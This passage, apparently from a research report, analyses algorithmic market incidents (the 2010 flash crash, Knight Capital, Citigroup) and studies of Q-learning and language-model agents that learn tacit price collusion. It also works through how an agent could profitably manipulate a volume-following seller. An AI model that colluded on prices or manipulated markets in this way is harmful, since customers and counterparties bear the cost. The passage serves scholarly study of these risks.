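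CME Group's 5% figure is a better objection. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. For its sales to be less than 5% of current volume, either volume must have been growing by more than 80% a minute, or many of the program's orders weren't trading. The second is quite possible. A study by Menkveld and Yueshen, cited by Kirilenko and colleagues, found that half of the program's orders were limit orders, and the data company Nanex argued that the seller never sent any order that would trade immediately. Either way, other traders did over 95% of the selling in the worst minutes, so the loop between volume and selling can't fully explain the final plunge.

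### What the fast traders did

Aldridge concludes, citing Kirilenko and colleagues, that high-frequency traders amplified the crash but didn't trigger it. Kirilenko and colleagues' published finding is a little different. They compared how traders' holdings changed from second to second as prices moved, over the three previous days and during the crash. While the price was falling, this relationship didn't change significantly for the high-frequency traders, but it did for the slower market makers.

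But a trader can make a fall worse without changing its behaviour. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders made about 34% of the sales that traded immediately against the best bid, but 55% of those sales in the last 100 contracts before the bid dropped. They took the last of the bids just before the price moved, and often bought again at the new, lower price. This may be harmless when new bids quickly replace the old ones, but on 6 May the bids were running out. Shortly before the pause, high-frequency traders also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further as they sold.

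Kirilenko and colleagues say that their comparison of holdings and prices can't establish cause, because each affects the other. They also mention that the joint report drew on an early version of their paper, so the two accounts aren't independent.

In 2015 the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, the London spoofer, of contributing to the crash. His false sell orders had been in the order book for more than two hours that day and may well have discouraged buyers, but he had switched off his layering program by about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. His $200 million of orders were also small compared with the fund company's $4.1 billion. He designed his spoofing to move the price, but it could have contributed to the crash even if he didn't intend to cause one.

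### Knight Capital's old code

The 2010 program followed its instructions, but on 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, did something nobody at the firm wanted.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the error to a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Knight's router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg.

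In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old switch for Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. When customer orders reached that server on 1 August, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer had the count that would have stopped it.

While processing 212 small customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight did more than half of all the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

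Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". The SEC says Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and didn't act on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

This crash needed no feedback from other traders, because Power Peg would have kept sending orders however they responded. It was also a very expensive way to move prices, as Fischel and Ross would have predicted, because Knight bought shares at prices its own orders had raised and then had to sell them. Power Peg did not track whether it was making money, whereas a learning agent rewarded with profit would at least have had a reason to stop.

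### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion, covering 349 stocks. The trader had typed the order's value into the field for the number of units, according to The TRADE's *Trader’s error sees Citigroup Global Markets face £61 million penalty*.

According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's bank supervisor, the order set off 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader couldn't override the warnings that were blocks, but could dismiss the rest without reading them. Citigroup's New York desk had a limit on the total value of an order that would have stopped this one, but the London desk had no such limit.

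The FCA, which regulates conduct in British markets, says Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the order and let $189 billion (the Prudential Regulation Authority says $196 billion) through to a trading algorithm. The algorithm was built to sell the order in portions over the rest of the day. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes, by which time the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, 24 times the intended amount. The team that should have caught the mistake was on leave, and its replacement didn't react to 284 alerts.

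*Citi fined £62mil after UK trader triggered 2022 flash crash* (Free Malaysia Today, 2024) reports that share prices in Stockholm plunged for five minutes and that the fall wiped as much as €300 billion off European markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority says more cautiously that Citigroup's sales coincided with a material movement in several European indices. It was investigating Citigroup's controls and doesn't estimate how much of the fall the sales caused.

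The same notice describes an earlier mistake, from May 2018, that looks much like Athena's manipulation of closing prices. A client wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, and Citigroup planned to buy and sell that number at the closing price so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Citigroup's staff noticed only that the purchase had been rejected, and resubmitted it as an order for 2 million shares with no limit on the price. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning. Unlike Athena, Citigroup had no matching sale at the closing price, and it lost $2.7 million.

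### Could a learning agent come to seek crashes?

The fund company, Knight and Citigroup had no reason to want a crash, but other traders can profit from one. Anyone who bought E-minis at 2:45:28 on 6 May 2010 and sold them at 3:08 made roughly 5% in 23 minutes.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warns that trading models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make such events more likely. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, issued the warning. The report describes a scenario in which firms give advanced models more autonomy than they have now, and it cites no experiment or incident in which a model behaved this way.

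The document's other evidence is about how firms use AI. People in the market told the Bank that trading firms were experimenting with autonomous strategies but mostly ran neural networks within fixed rules and under human supervision. British financial firms surveyed by the Bank described only 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous. The Committee's separate worry, that firms with similar models could all sell at once, is closer to what happened in 2010 because it doesn't require any model to aim for a crash.

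A committee of British MPs later recommended AI-specific stress tests. In April 2026 the Bank of England replied that it was analysing scenarios for how AI might affect the economy and core financial markets, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. This analysis can show how much damage a crash would do, but testing the Committee's warning would require training an agent in a market that its own orders could destabilise.

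Q-learning could in principle produce this behaviour, because it credits an action with later rewards as well as immediate ones. Suppose an agent makes $50,000 more in a turbulent hour than in a calm one. Heavy selling costs it $3,000 and raises the chance of turbulence in the next hour from 1% to 8%. The extra seven percentage points are worth $3,500 on average, so the selling is profitable, and the agent can learn this without any concept of a crash.

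The agent would learn very slowly, though, because the advantage is $500 an hour and the $50,000 comes rarely and unpredictably. Even if nothing else affected its profit, it would need about 3,300 hours with heavy selling and as many without, roughly four years of American stock-market hours in total, before the difference was two standard errors above zero. A simulator could supply those hours much faster, but its designers would have few real crashes to base it on.

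Exploiting a seller who follows volume would be much easier to learn. Against the 2010 program, an agent could have bought contracts and immediately resold them to raise the volume. Every 100 contracts of extra volume would have led the program to try to sell nine more in the next minute. To add 1,000 sales, the agent would have had to buy and resell about 5,550 contracts. At the usual spread of $12.50 a contract, this would have cost about $69,000 before fees. If the extra sales had lowered the price by five of its smallest steps, also $12.50 each, a bet against the index of about 1,110 contracts would have covered the cost. The agent would have had to guess that such a program was running, since other traders didn't know the size of the fund company's order. But it would have seen whether the tactic worked within a minute or two and could have tried again, instead of waiting years for a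 crash.

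## Learning algorithms that keep prices away from competition

The agents described so far profited by pushing a price somewhere it wouldn't otherwise have gone. A shop sets its own prices, but if it raises them, it usually loses customers to a cheaper rival. If every shop kept its prices high, they would all earn more. When sellers do this without any agreement or message, economists call it tacit collusion, and they call the resulting prices supracompetitive. In simulations, pricing algorithms rewarded only with their own profits often end up charging such prices, but economists disagree about why.

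### The profit index

To measure how far sellers are from competition, researchers compare their profits with two benchmarks. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium, the set of prices at which no seller can earn more by changing only its own price. The monopoly benchmark is the set of prices that brings the sellers the most profit in total. The index is

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

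where π̄ is the sellers' average profit, π with the superscript *N* is the competitive profit and π with the superscript *M* is the monopoly profit. It is 0 under competition and 1 under full monopoly.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used this index in the best-known experiment on the subject. Their simulated market has two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, which we can think of as a dollar. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is

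$$q_1 = \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

so a seller who undercuts its rival gains many customers but not all of them. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. With 1,000 customers, the formula gives the following results.

| Both sellers charge | Units each sells | Profit each | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.473 (competition) | 471 | $223 | 0 |
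| $1.70 | 435 | $304 | 0.71 |
| $1.925 (monopoly) | 365 | $337 | 1 |

At $1.70 the index is (304 − 223)/(337 − 223), or 0.71, although the price is halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, because the first increases above the competitive price add the most profit. Some researchers apply the same formula to prices instead of profits, which gives lower numbers for the same behaviour.

### Two sellers that learn by trial and error

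Both sellers in the experiment used Q-learning. Each saw only the two prices from the previous period and then chose one of 15 prices between $1.43 and $1.97. There were 225 possible pairs of previous prices, so each seller had a table of 3,375 estimates to fill in. The sellers began by choosing prices at random and experimented less over time. Their only reward was their own profit. Nobody told them how customers behave or asked them to cooperate, and they could not send each other messages.

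Calvano and colleagues ran the market 1,000 times for each of 10,000 combinations of learning speed and amount of experimentation. The average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination, and it was 0.85 for one that they studied closely.

Calvano and colleagues then removed the conditions that make collusion possible. Sellers with no memory of past prices can't punish a rival for undercutting, and their profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Impatient sellers, who care little about future profits, have no reason to fear punishment. As they made the sellers less patient, the index fell from over 0.80 to 0.16. An index of about 0.12 can arise from rounding alone, because the exact competitive price isn't among the 15 choices. When they made the sellers even less patient, the index rose slightly, which the theory of collusion doesn't predict.

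### A forced price cut

High prices could mean that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting, or that they hadn't learned that undercutting was profitable. To find out which, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, and then let it return to its learned strategy.

Suppose both sellers are charging $1.78 and earning about $323 per 1,000 customers. If one of them drops its price to $1.62, it earns $355 in that period while the other's profit falls to $236. In the next period, the other seller cuts its own price by about 13%, to roughly $1.54, however large the original cut was. The seller that cut first also charges about that much, so both earn around $250, and the first seller has now lost more than twice what it gained. The two then raise their prices step by step, and in most cases they are back at the old level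 after five to seven periods.

The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and reduced the seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4% on average. After a small forced cut, both sellers priced below the level of that cut. Calvano and colleagues argue that punishment would produce this overshoot, while a system merely drifting back to its resting point would not.

### Slow training and matched settings

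With settings in the middle of the range, the sellers took 850,000 periods on average to learn. *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning* calculates that this would take more than three years on Amazon, even if a seller changed its price 30 times an hour, the most that Amazon's software allows.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start rising long before learning ends, and that a firm could train its software in a simulation before using it. But training with one rival prepares the software poorly for another. When the researchers paired sellers from different runs, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that is still tens of thousands of periods, or weeks to months at Amazon's fastest rate. Other methods may be faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds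 that learners based on neural networks reached collusive strategies sooner than Q-learning did in some of its runs.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026), in *Artificial Collusion*, object that Q-learning finds collusive strategies too slowly to matter to the firm. The simulated sellers discount each period's profit by 5%, so a profit 100 periods away counts for less than 1% of the same profit today. A firm this impatient would never wait 850,000 periods. A real firm that changes its prices every few minutes would barely discount the next period's profit. But Calvano and colleagues found that collusion also weakens when the discount factor is very close to 1, because Q-learning then works badly.

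Den Boer and colleagues also point out that the two sellers use the same algorithm with the same settings and the same list of prices, and start at the same moment. Each firm is committed to Q-learning, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers considered outperforms it. The researchers argue that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to match their software so closely.

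This is a strong objection to treating the experiment as a forecast, but the result held under many changes to the market. The index was 0.64 with three sellers, 0.56 with four, and still 0.70 with 100 possible prices instead of 15. It fell below 0.60 when a seller entered and left at random. But Calvano and colleagues changed these features one at a time, and they call for tests in which the sellers use different kinds of algorithm.

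### Strategy or failed learning?

A seller can also keep its price high because it hasn't learned that undercutting is profitable. Suppose it tries $1.62 early on, when its rival is also experimenting and happens to charge $1.43. The seller earns $185, but it would have earned $355 if the rival had charged $1.78. If it sees a few results like this and then stops experimenting, it may never discover that undercutting works. When both sellers make this mistake, both earn high profits even though neither threatens to punish the other for cutting its price.

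*Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically that, under certain conditions, Q-learning sellers keep charging high prices after they stop experimenting because they never learned the value of undercutting. Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if a system of rewards and punishments sustains it, and spurious if the algorithms have merely failed to discover that undercutting would pay.

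*Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) found apparent collusion among simple learning algorithms that bought and sold a storable good, with an application to batteries. The algorithms knew only past market prices and their own payoffs. Abada and Lambin argue that the apparent collusion could come from too little exploration and needn't reflect any sophistication. Later work by Abada and others supports this. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), that work found no collusion among Q-learning sellers that explored enough.

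Ordinary Q-learning updates only its estimate of what the price a seller actually charged will earn. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had short-sighted sellers also work out what every other price would have earned in that period, and prices fell to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues responded in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that the outcome depends on how the algorithms explore, and that algorithms which explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

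### What an ideal rival would earn

The two explanations predict different results if we stop both sellers from learning and calculate the most profitable plan against one of them. If punishment sustains the high prices, no plan should earn more than charging them too. If the sellers simply never learned to undercut, some plan should earn more. The forced price cut tests only one plan, undercutting once and then returning to the old strategy.

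Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, did this calculation for 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the same simulated market. They first confirmed the earlier findings. Their price-based index averaged 0.67, equivalent to about 0.87 on the profit index if both sellers charge the same price. When one seller was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own in 1,013 pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of them.

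The best plan against a rival whose strategy was frozen raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already following their best plan, and only one pair had both sellers doing so.

Such a gain can arise from a flaw in one seller's table. Suppose the seller charges $1.89 again whenever it has just charged $1.89 and its rival $1.66. The rival can then keep charging $1.66 and earn about $400 per 1,000 customers each period, compared with $323 when both charge $1.78. The learned tables probably contain many such flaws, because the sellers rarely visited most of the 225 situations once they had stopped experimenting. A single price cut followed by a return to the old strategy won't reveal most of them.

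Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced one seller in each pair to raise its price. The other seller cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after being undercut. This would be a strange punishment, since the price rise had helped the seller that responded. The researchers then paired the trained sellers with a program that charges a high price until it is undercut, then charges the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut it.

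Some of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's other evidence is weaker. In 89% of pairs, prices eventually return to the same point or cycle from every starting point, which they take as a sign that the sellers aren't responding to undercutting as such. But sellers that punish undercutting briefly and then forgive it would also return to the high price from every starting point. Calvano and colleagues had reported nearly the same figure, 92%, and saw it as cooperation restarting.

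The two papers also conflict. Calvano and colleagues report that in about half of their runs, each seller was playing a best response to the other in the situations they actually reached, and that the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe this measure considers only changing the price for one period and then returning to the learned strategy. Calvano and colleagues describe their method as solving a system of linear equations, which fits this reading, because finding the best action in every situation isn't a linear problem. Training may explain part of the gap. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their strategies settled, as in the original experiment, the best plan gained 10.4%. Five pairs are very few, and the best way to settle the matter would be to apply the full calculation to the original 1,000 runs.

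On present evidence, the high prices are real, and the sellers react to a rival's price cut in a way that makes a single cut unprofitable. But they haven't learned a strategy that would still work against a capable rival. A competitor with better software would go along with the high prices if punishment sustained them, but would undercut them if they result from failed learning.

### German petrol stations

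Petrol stations in Germany provide some of the best evidence from a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied how margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs, changed after pricing software spread. Stations don't announce when they start using such software, so the economists inferred it from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose only after both had adopted the software, according to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a study of collusion among language models. Margins didn't rise at stations with no local competitor.

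If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, stations without local competitors should have benefited too. They did not, so the software seems to have weakened competition between stations.

The data don't show how margins rose. Assad and colleagues observed prices but not the programs that set them, and a sudden change in pricing habits could come from software that learns by trial and error or from software that follows written rules. Two stations whose programs follow a fixed rule of matching each other's increases could also end up with high margins. In the terms used for manipulation, the higher margins could be designed, learned or a side effect.

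Even software that only tries to estimate demand can have this effect. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple pricing programs can produce high prices without any punishment. This could happen, for example, if a program ignores competitors when it estimates demand. In the simulated market above, a seller that raises its price from $1.473 to $1.70 loses 44% of its sales if its rival's price stays the same, but only 8% if its rival makes the same increase. If the two prices have tended to move together, a program that uses only its own price will estimate that raising it loses few sales, and will raise it.

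### Why informed traders gain by holding back

Calvano and colleagues warned that their results don't apply directly to financial markets, where supply and demand work differently. They also noted that trading is fast enough for millions of interactions to occur within days or even hours. At one period per second, 850,000 periods would take about 36 American trading days.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) built such a market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* by extending Kyle's model to two or more informed traders. The market maker still sets the price from the total of their orders and other traders' random orders, which economists call noise. Each period, the traders trade a new asset that pays out its value at the end of the period, as an option or future does when it expires.

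The informed traders move the price through their orders rather than posting prices as shops do. Suppose two of them, A and B, know that an asset is worth $1.20 more than its usual price. Also suppose that each share they buy raises the price by a tenth of a cent. The random orders average out to zero.

| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 | 400 | $0.80 | $160 | $160 |
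| Both hold back | 300 | 300 | $0.60 | $180 | $180 |
| Only B holds back | 450 | 300 | $0.75 | $202.50 | $135 |

Each trader's purchases make the asset more expensive for the other. If both buy less, they each earn $180 instead of $160, because the lower price more than makes up for the smaller quantity. But if B keeps to the smaller quantity, A can earn another $22.50 by buying 450 shares. If both bought 350 shares, they would each make $175, and the profit index would be (175 − 160)/(180 − 160), or 0.75.

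Holding back also makes the price less informative. The price moves 80 cents towards a value $1.20 away when the traders compete, but only 60 cents when they hold back. These traders gain by keeping the price from reaching the asset's value, whereas a trader in the round trips and benchmark schemes described earlier gained by pushing the price away from it.

The example leaves out one thing: a market maker who expects informed traders to hold back will respond differently to their orders. In the full model, the price is

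$$p = \frac{\xi}{\xi^2+\theta}\,y + \frac{\xi^2}{\xi^2+\theta}\,\bar{v} + \frac{\theta}{\xi^2+\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[v \mid y]$$

where *y* is the total of the informed and random orders, *v̄* is the asset's usual value and the last term contains the market maker's best guess of its actual value, given those orders. The parameter θ (theta) measures how much the market maker cares about setting an accurate price. The parameter ξ (xi) measures the presence of investors who ignore news and simply buy more when the price is below the usual value. If there are no such investors, ξ is zero and the price equals the market maker's best guess, as in Kyle's model. If there are very many, the price moves in proportion to the orders, whatever they may reveal about the asset.

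### Punishment triggered by prices

Dou and colleagues replaced the informed traders with Q-learning algorithms. Each algorithm's inputs were the current asset's value and the previous asset's value and price. The inputs didn't include the other traders' orders, and each algorithm's reward was its own trading profit.

Under some conditions, the algorithms learned to hold back and to punish traders who didn't. In the example, the price should rise by about 60 cents if both traders hold back. If it rises by 75 cents, somebody has probably bought too much, and the algorithms trade aggressively in the next period. Everyone's profits fall for a while, and then the algorithms hold back again.

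Dou and colleagues explain how the algorithms reach this pattern. At first all of them trade at random, and each estimates that aggressive trading earns the most. As experimentation fades, they all trade aggressively against one another, and their estimates of what aggressive trading earns fall. Through occasional experiments, they then learn that trading less earns more after a period in which the price moved only moderately. Trading less makes another moderate price move likely, so the same situation recurs. After a large price move, however, aggressive trading still has the highest estimate, so the algorithms return to it. This return works as a punishment, even though the algorithms have no information that competitors exist.

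This requires traders to be able to infer from prices what the others did. A rise of 75 cents instead of 60 is easy to recognise if random orders usually move the price by two cents, but means very little if they usually move it by 50. Dou and colleagues prove that even perfectly rational traders can't sustain this kind of collusion when there is too much noise or when too few investors ignore news. In the second case, the market maker concentrates on working out what the informed traders know, so those traders have to trade cautiously anyway to protect their information, and they can infer too little about each other's orders from prices.

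Under these conditions, algorithms sometimes punish traders who did nothing wrong. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, found this among Q-learning algorithms in another simulated market. Low prices there set off price wars, whether the cause was weak demand or a deliberate deviation.

### A shared learning bias

In markets with more noise or fewer investors who ignore news, the algorithms didn't learn to punish one another. They still earned more than competitive profits across a wide range of these markets, because they all underestimated the profits from aggressive trading.

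Suppose trader A estimates that buying 450 shares earns $202.50 and buying 300 earns $180, which are the correct averages when B buys 300. A buys 450, but random buyers want 1,000 shares in the same period and push the price up by another dollar, so A loses $247.50. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring later periods, the estimate for 450 shares drops to 0.9 × 202.50 − 0.1 × 247.50, or $157.50. A now prefers to buy 300 shares, so it has little chance to learn that 450 earns more on average.

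A lucky period affects the estimate for less time than an unlucky one. If random sellers push the price down by a dollar, the estimate for 450 shares rises to $247.50. A then keeps buying 450, sees more ordinary results, and the estimate comes back down. Bad luck also lowers the estimates for large orders more. The unlucky period that lowered the estimate for 450 shares by $45 would have lowered the estimate for 300 shares by $30.

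Each algorithm would earn more if it traded more, but because they all trade too little, they all earn more than they would under competition. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", in contrast to collusion through "artificial intelligence", which relies on price-triggered punishments. Collusion through "artificial stupidity" is hard to describe as learned manipulation, because the algorithms profit from failing to maximise their reward.

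The table compares the two routes. The last row comes from an earlier version of the paper, dated March 2025.

| | Punishment | Learning bias |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | must be low | can be high |
| Investors who ignore news | must be numerous | can be few |
| Effect of less noise | more collusion | less collusion |
| Effect of more patient traders | more collusion | little change |
| Effect of fewer informed traders | more collusion | more collusion |
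| Main source of the extra profit | investors who ignore news | traders who send random orders |

The opposite responses to noise are good evidence that there are two separate mechanisms. Under both, when the algorithms profited more, prices were less informative, pricing errors were larger, and it was harder to trade without moving the price.

### Would trading firms behave like this?

All the algorithms in the simulations were identical, with the same settings. The March version defends this by arguing that firms may build their trading systems on similar models. It also argues that firms wouldn't want to adopt a better algorithm, because competitors would improve theirs too, until nobody made much money.

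But that argument assumes that the firms are colluding over which software to use. A firm that could earn $202.50 instead of $180 would be tempted to upgrade, especially if it expected its competitors to do so anyway. The learning bias may be easier to remove than the punishments. Dou and colleagues found that more experimentation does little to correct the bias in noisy markets, but giving less weight to each new result reduces it. A firm could make that change by itself, although its algorithm would then learn more slowly. The punishments might persist even with better software, but showing this would require the calculation that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made for sellers, in which an ideal trader plays against the frozen algorithms.

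Training would also take longer in this model than the speed of financial markets suggests. A period ends when the asset pays out, and Dou and colleagues' main example of an asset is an option or future close to expiry. If that happened once a day and learning took as many periods as it did for Calvano's sellers, training would take more than 3,000 years. Firms would have to train their algorithms in simulations, where the algorithms might learn to coordinate with simulated competitors instead of real ones.

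The columnist Aaron Brown objects to the whole idea in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025). He points out that colluding means having a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that the algorithms have no agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair criticism of the word "collusion", particularly for the learning bias, and American antitrust law also generally requires an agreement. Dou and colleagues instead define collusion by its results: traders earn more than they would under competition, and each could gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense.

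The claim in Brown's title is harder to accept. Informed traders ordinarily limit their orders to avoid moving the price against themselves, but the competitive benchmark already accounts for this. In the example, a trader seeking only its own profit buys 400 shares when its competitor does the same, and stops there because of its own effect on the price. When both buy 300, each could earn another $22.50 by buying more. Fear of punishment or a mistaken estimate would explain why they don't, but ordinary caution doesn't. The traders' combined profit is also $40 higher than under competition, and that money comes from whoever takes the other side of their trades.

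## Language models that set prices or trade

Unlike the Q-learning sellers and traders, a language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text, including economics textbooks, court cases and business advice. A firm can tell it what to do in a few sentences. The model usually doesn't change while it sets prices. In each period it reads the instruction, a record of recent prices and sales, and any notes it wrote in earlier periods, and then replies with a new price.

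This removes one of the main objections to the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, that no firm would wait 850,000 periods for its software to learn. But it also makes the results harder to classify, because profit directly changes a Q-learning seller's estimates, whereas a language model is only instructed to pursue profit, and its behaviour depends on how it interprets the instruction. Firms have already begun to use such tools. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) mentions Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace.

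### Two shops run by GPT-4

Fish and colleagues (last revised August 2026) put language models into Calvano's two-seller market, where each unit costs the seller $1, the competitive price is $1.47 and the monopoly price is about $1.92. To choose a model, they first had several of them run a shop with no competitor, so collusion was impossible. Only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price. Claude 2.1 abandoned two of its three runs, citing concerns about manipulating prices.

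Each GPT-4 agent then competed against another. It saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits. It had no information about how customers respond to prices or what kind of competitor it faced, and the two agents could communicate only through their prices. According to the instruction, the agent's "TOP PRIORITY" was "to set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run". The instruction did not suggest cooperating, retaliating or avoiding price wars.

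The instruction had two possible endings. The profit wording told the agent to explore many strategies but avoid "actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting wording encouraged "possibly risky or aggressive options" and added that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times, for 300 periods. With the undercutting wording, final prices averaged $1.69 and the profit index was about 0.55. With the profit wording, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

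The undercutting wording gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether a lower price usually sells more, all of them said yes under either wording. The added sentence apparently changed what they focused on. In a market with one agent of each kind, the agent with the undercutting wording earned more, so a firm that knew its competitor used the profit wording would have a good reason to choose the undercutting wording.

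Telling agents that early profit is always better than late profit did not change the average price, although it should have weakened collusion, as impatience did among Calvano's sellers. Agents given this instruction also mentioned price wars more often in their plans.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit wording with a much newer model, GPT-5.2. Prices averaged $1.79, but the profit index was only about 0.43. It would have been about 0.89 if both sellers had always charged $1.79. Prices must have varied considerably between runs or between sellers, so the average price overstates how well the agents colluded.

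Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the original experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit wording again led to higher prices than the undercutting wording. With the profit wording, prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the undercutting wording, the average price was below the competitive level, whereas the original experiment found high prices with both wordings.

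### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans for an explanation. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those warned against one. A model's stated reason may not be what drives its choice, so they tested whether such sentences affected prices. They returned finished runs to an earlier period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and had it choose a price again. The new prices were 3.9 cents higher on average. Using a sentence about undercutting instead lowered prices by 3.8 cents, so erasing the notes can't explain both results.

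This is good evidence that the agents act on what they write. But 3.9 cents is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so one such sentence accounts for only a small part of the increase, unless its effect builds up over many periods.

Fish and colleagues also found that each agent tended to lower its price after the other did, which they describe as consistent with reward and punishment. But the response was weak. After one agent cut its price by ten cents, the other cut its own by about one cent with the profit wording and about a fifth of a cent with the undercutting wording.

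In the earlier example, a seller drops its price from $1.78 to $1.62 for one period and gains $32 per 1,000 customers. If its competitor responded as weakly as the agents with the profit wording did, and the response faded at the rate Fish and colleagues measured, the seller would lose only about $17 in later periods, so undercutting would still be profitable. Against Calvano's Q-learning sellers, by contrast, the same cut cost more than twice what it gained.

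These estimates come from ordinary price movements, and a sudden large cut might provoke a much stronger reaction. Forcing one agent to make such a cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, would be a better test.

### Sellers with different goals or information

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked whether high prices persist when sellers differ. They mostly used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. They instructed each seller to maximise discounted profits, with a stated discount factor of 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for one that should care only about the current period. They did ten runs of each kind, ending each run once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

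| Sellers | Average price | Increase over the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient | $1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but one can't see the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, but one uses a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |

In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the seller without price data settled on $1.60. The other tried charging more, got no response, and ended up at $1.55. A difference in model size between the sellers didn't have this effect, although they took more than twice as long to settle. The patient model also faced Q-learning sellers trained in advance. Prices in those runs never settled and ended only 2 to 8% above the competitive level.

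Keppo and colleagues also conclude that collusion breaks down as the number of sellers grows, and fails to emerge with five. But their percentages compare every market with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price is lower when there are more sellers. Recalculating the competitive price from their demand formula gives a different result.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Increase as reported | Increase recalculated |
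|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Four sellers priced about as far above the competitive level as two did. Five sellers never met the stopping rule, but their prices were well above the competitive level. The $1.51 in the table is the average of the lowest price in each of their runs. Three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, perhaps because that price, $2.00, is a round number and easy to settle on.

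Keppo and colleagues then repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, running each test five times. Two patient sellers charged $2.31, far above the monopoly price. At that price each would earn about $239 per 1,000 customers, only slightly more than the $223 they would earn under competition. Pairing a patient seller with an impatient one lowered the average price to $2.00, at which each would earn about $333, almost the monopoly profit. The difference in patience lowered prices, as Keppo and colleagues expected, but it would have raised the sellers' profits.

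### Four companies' models in one market

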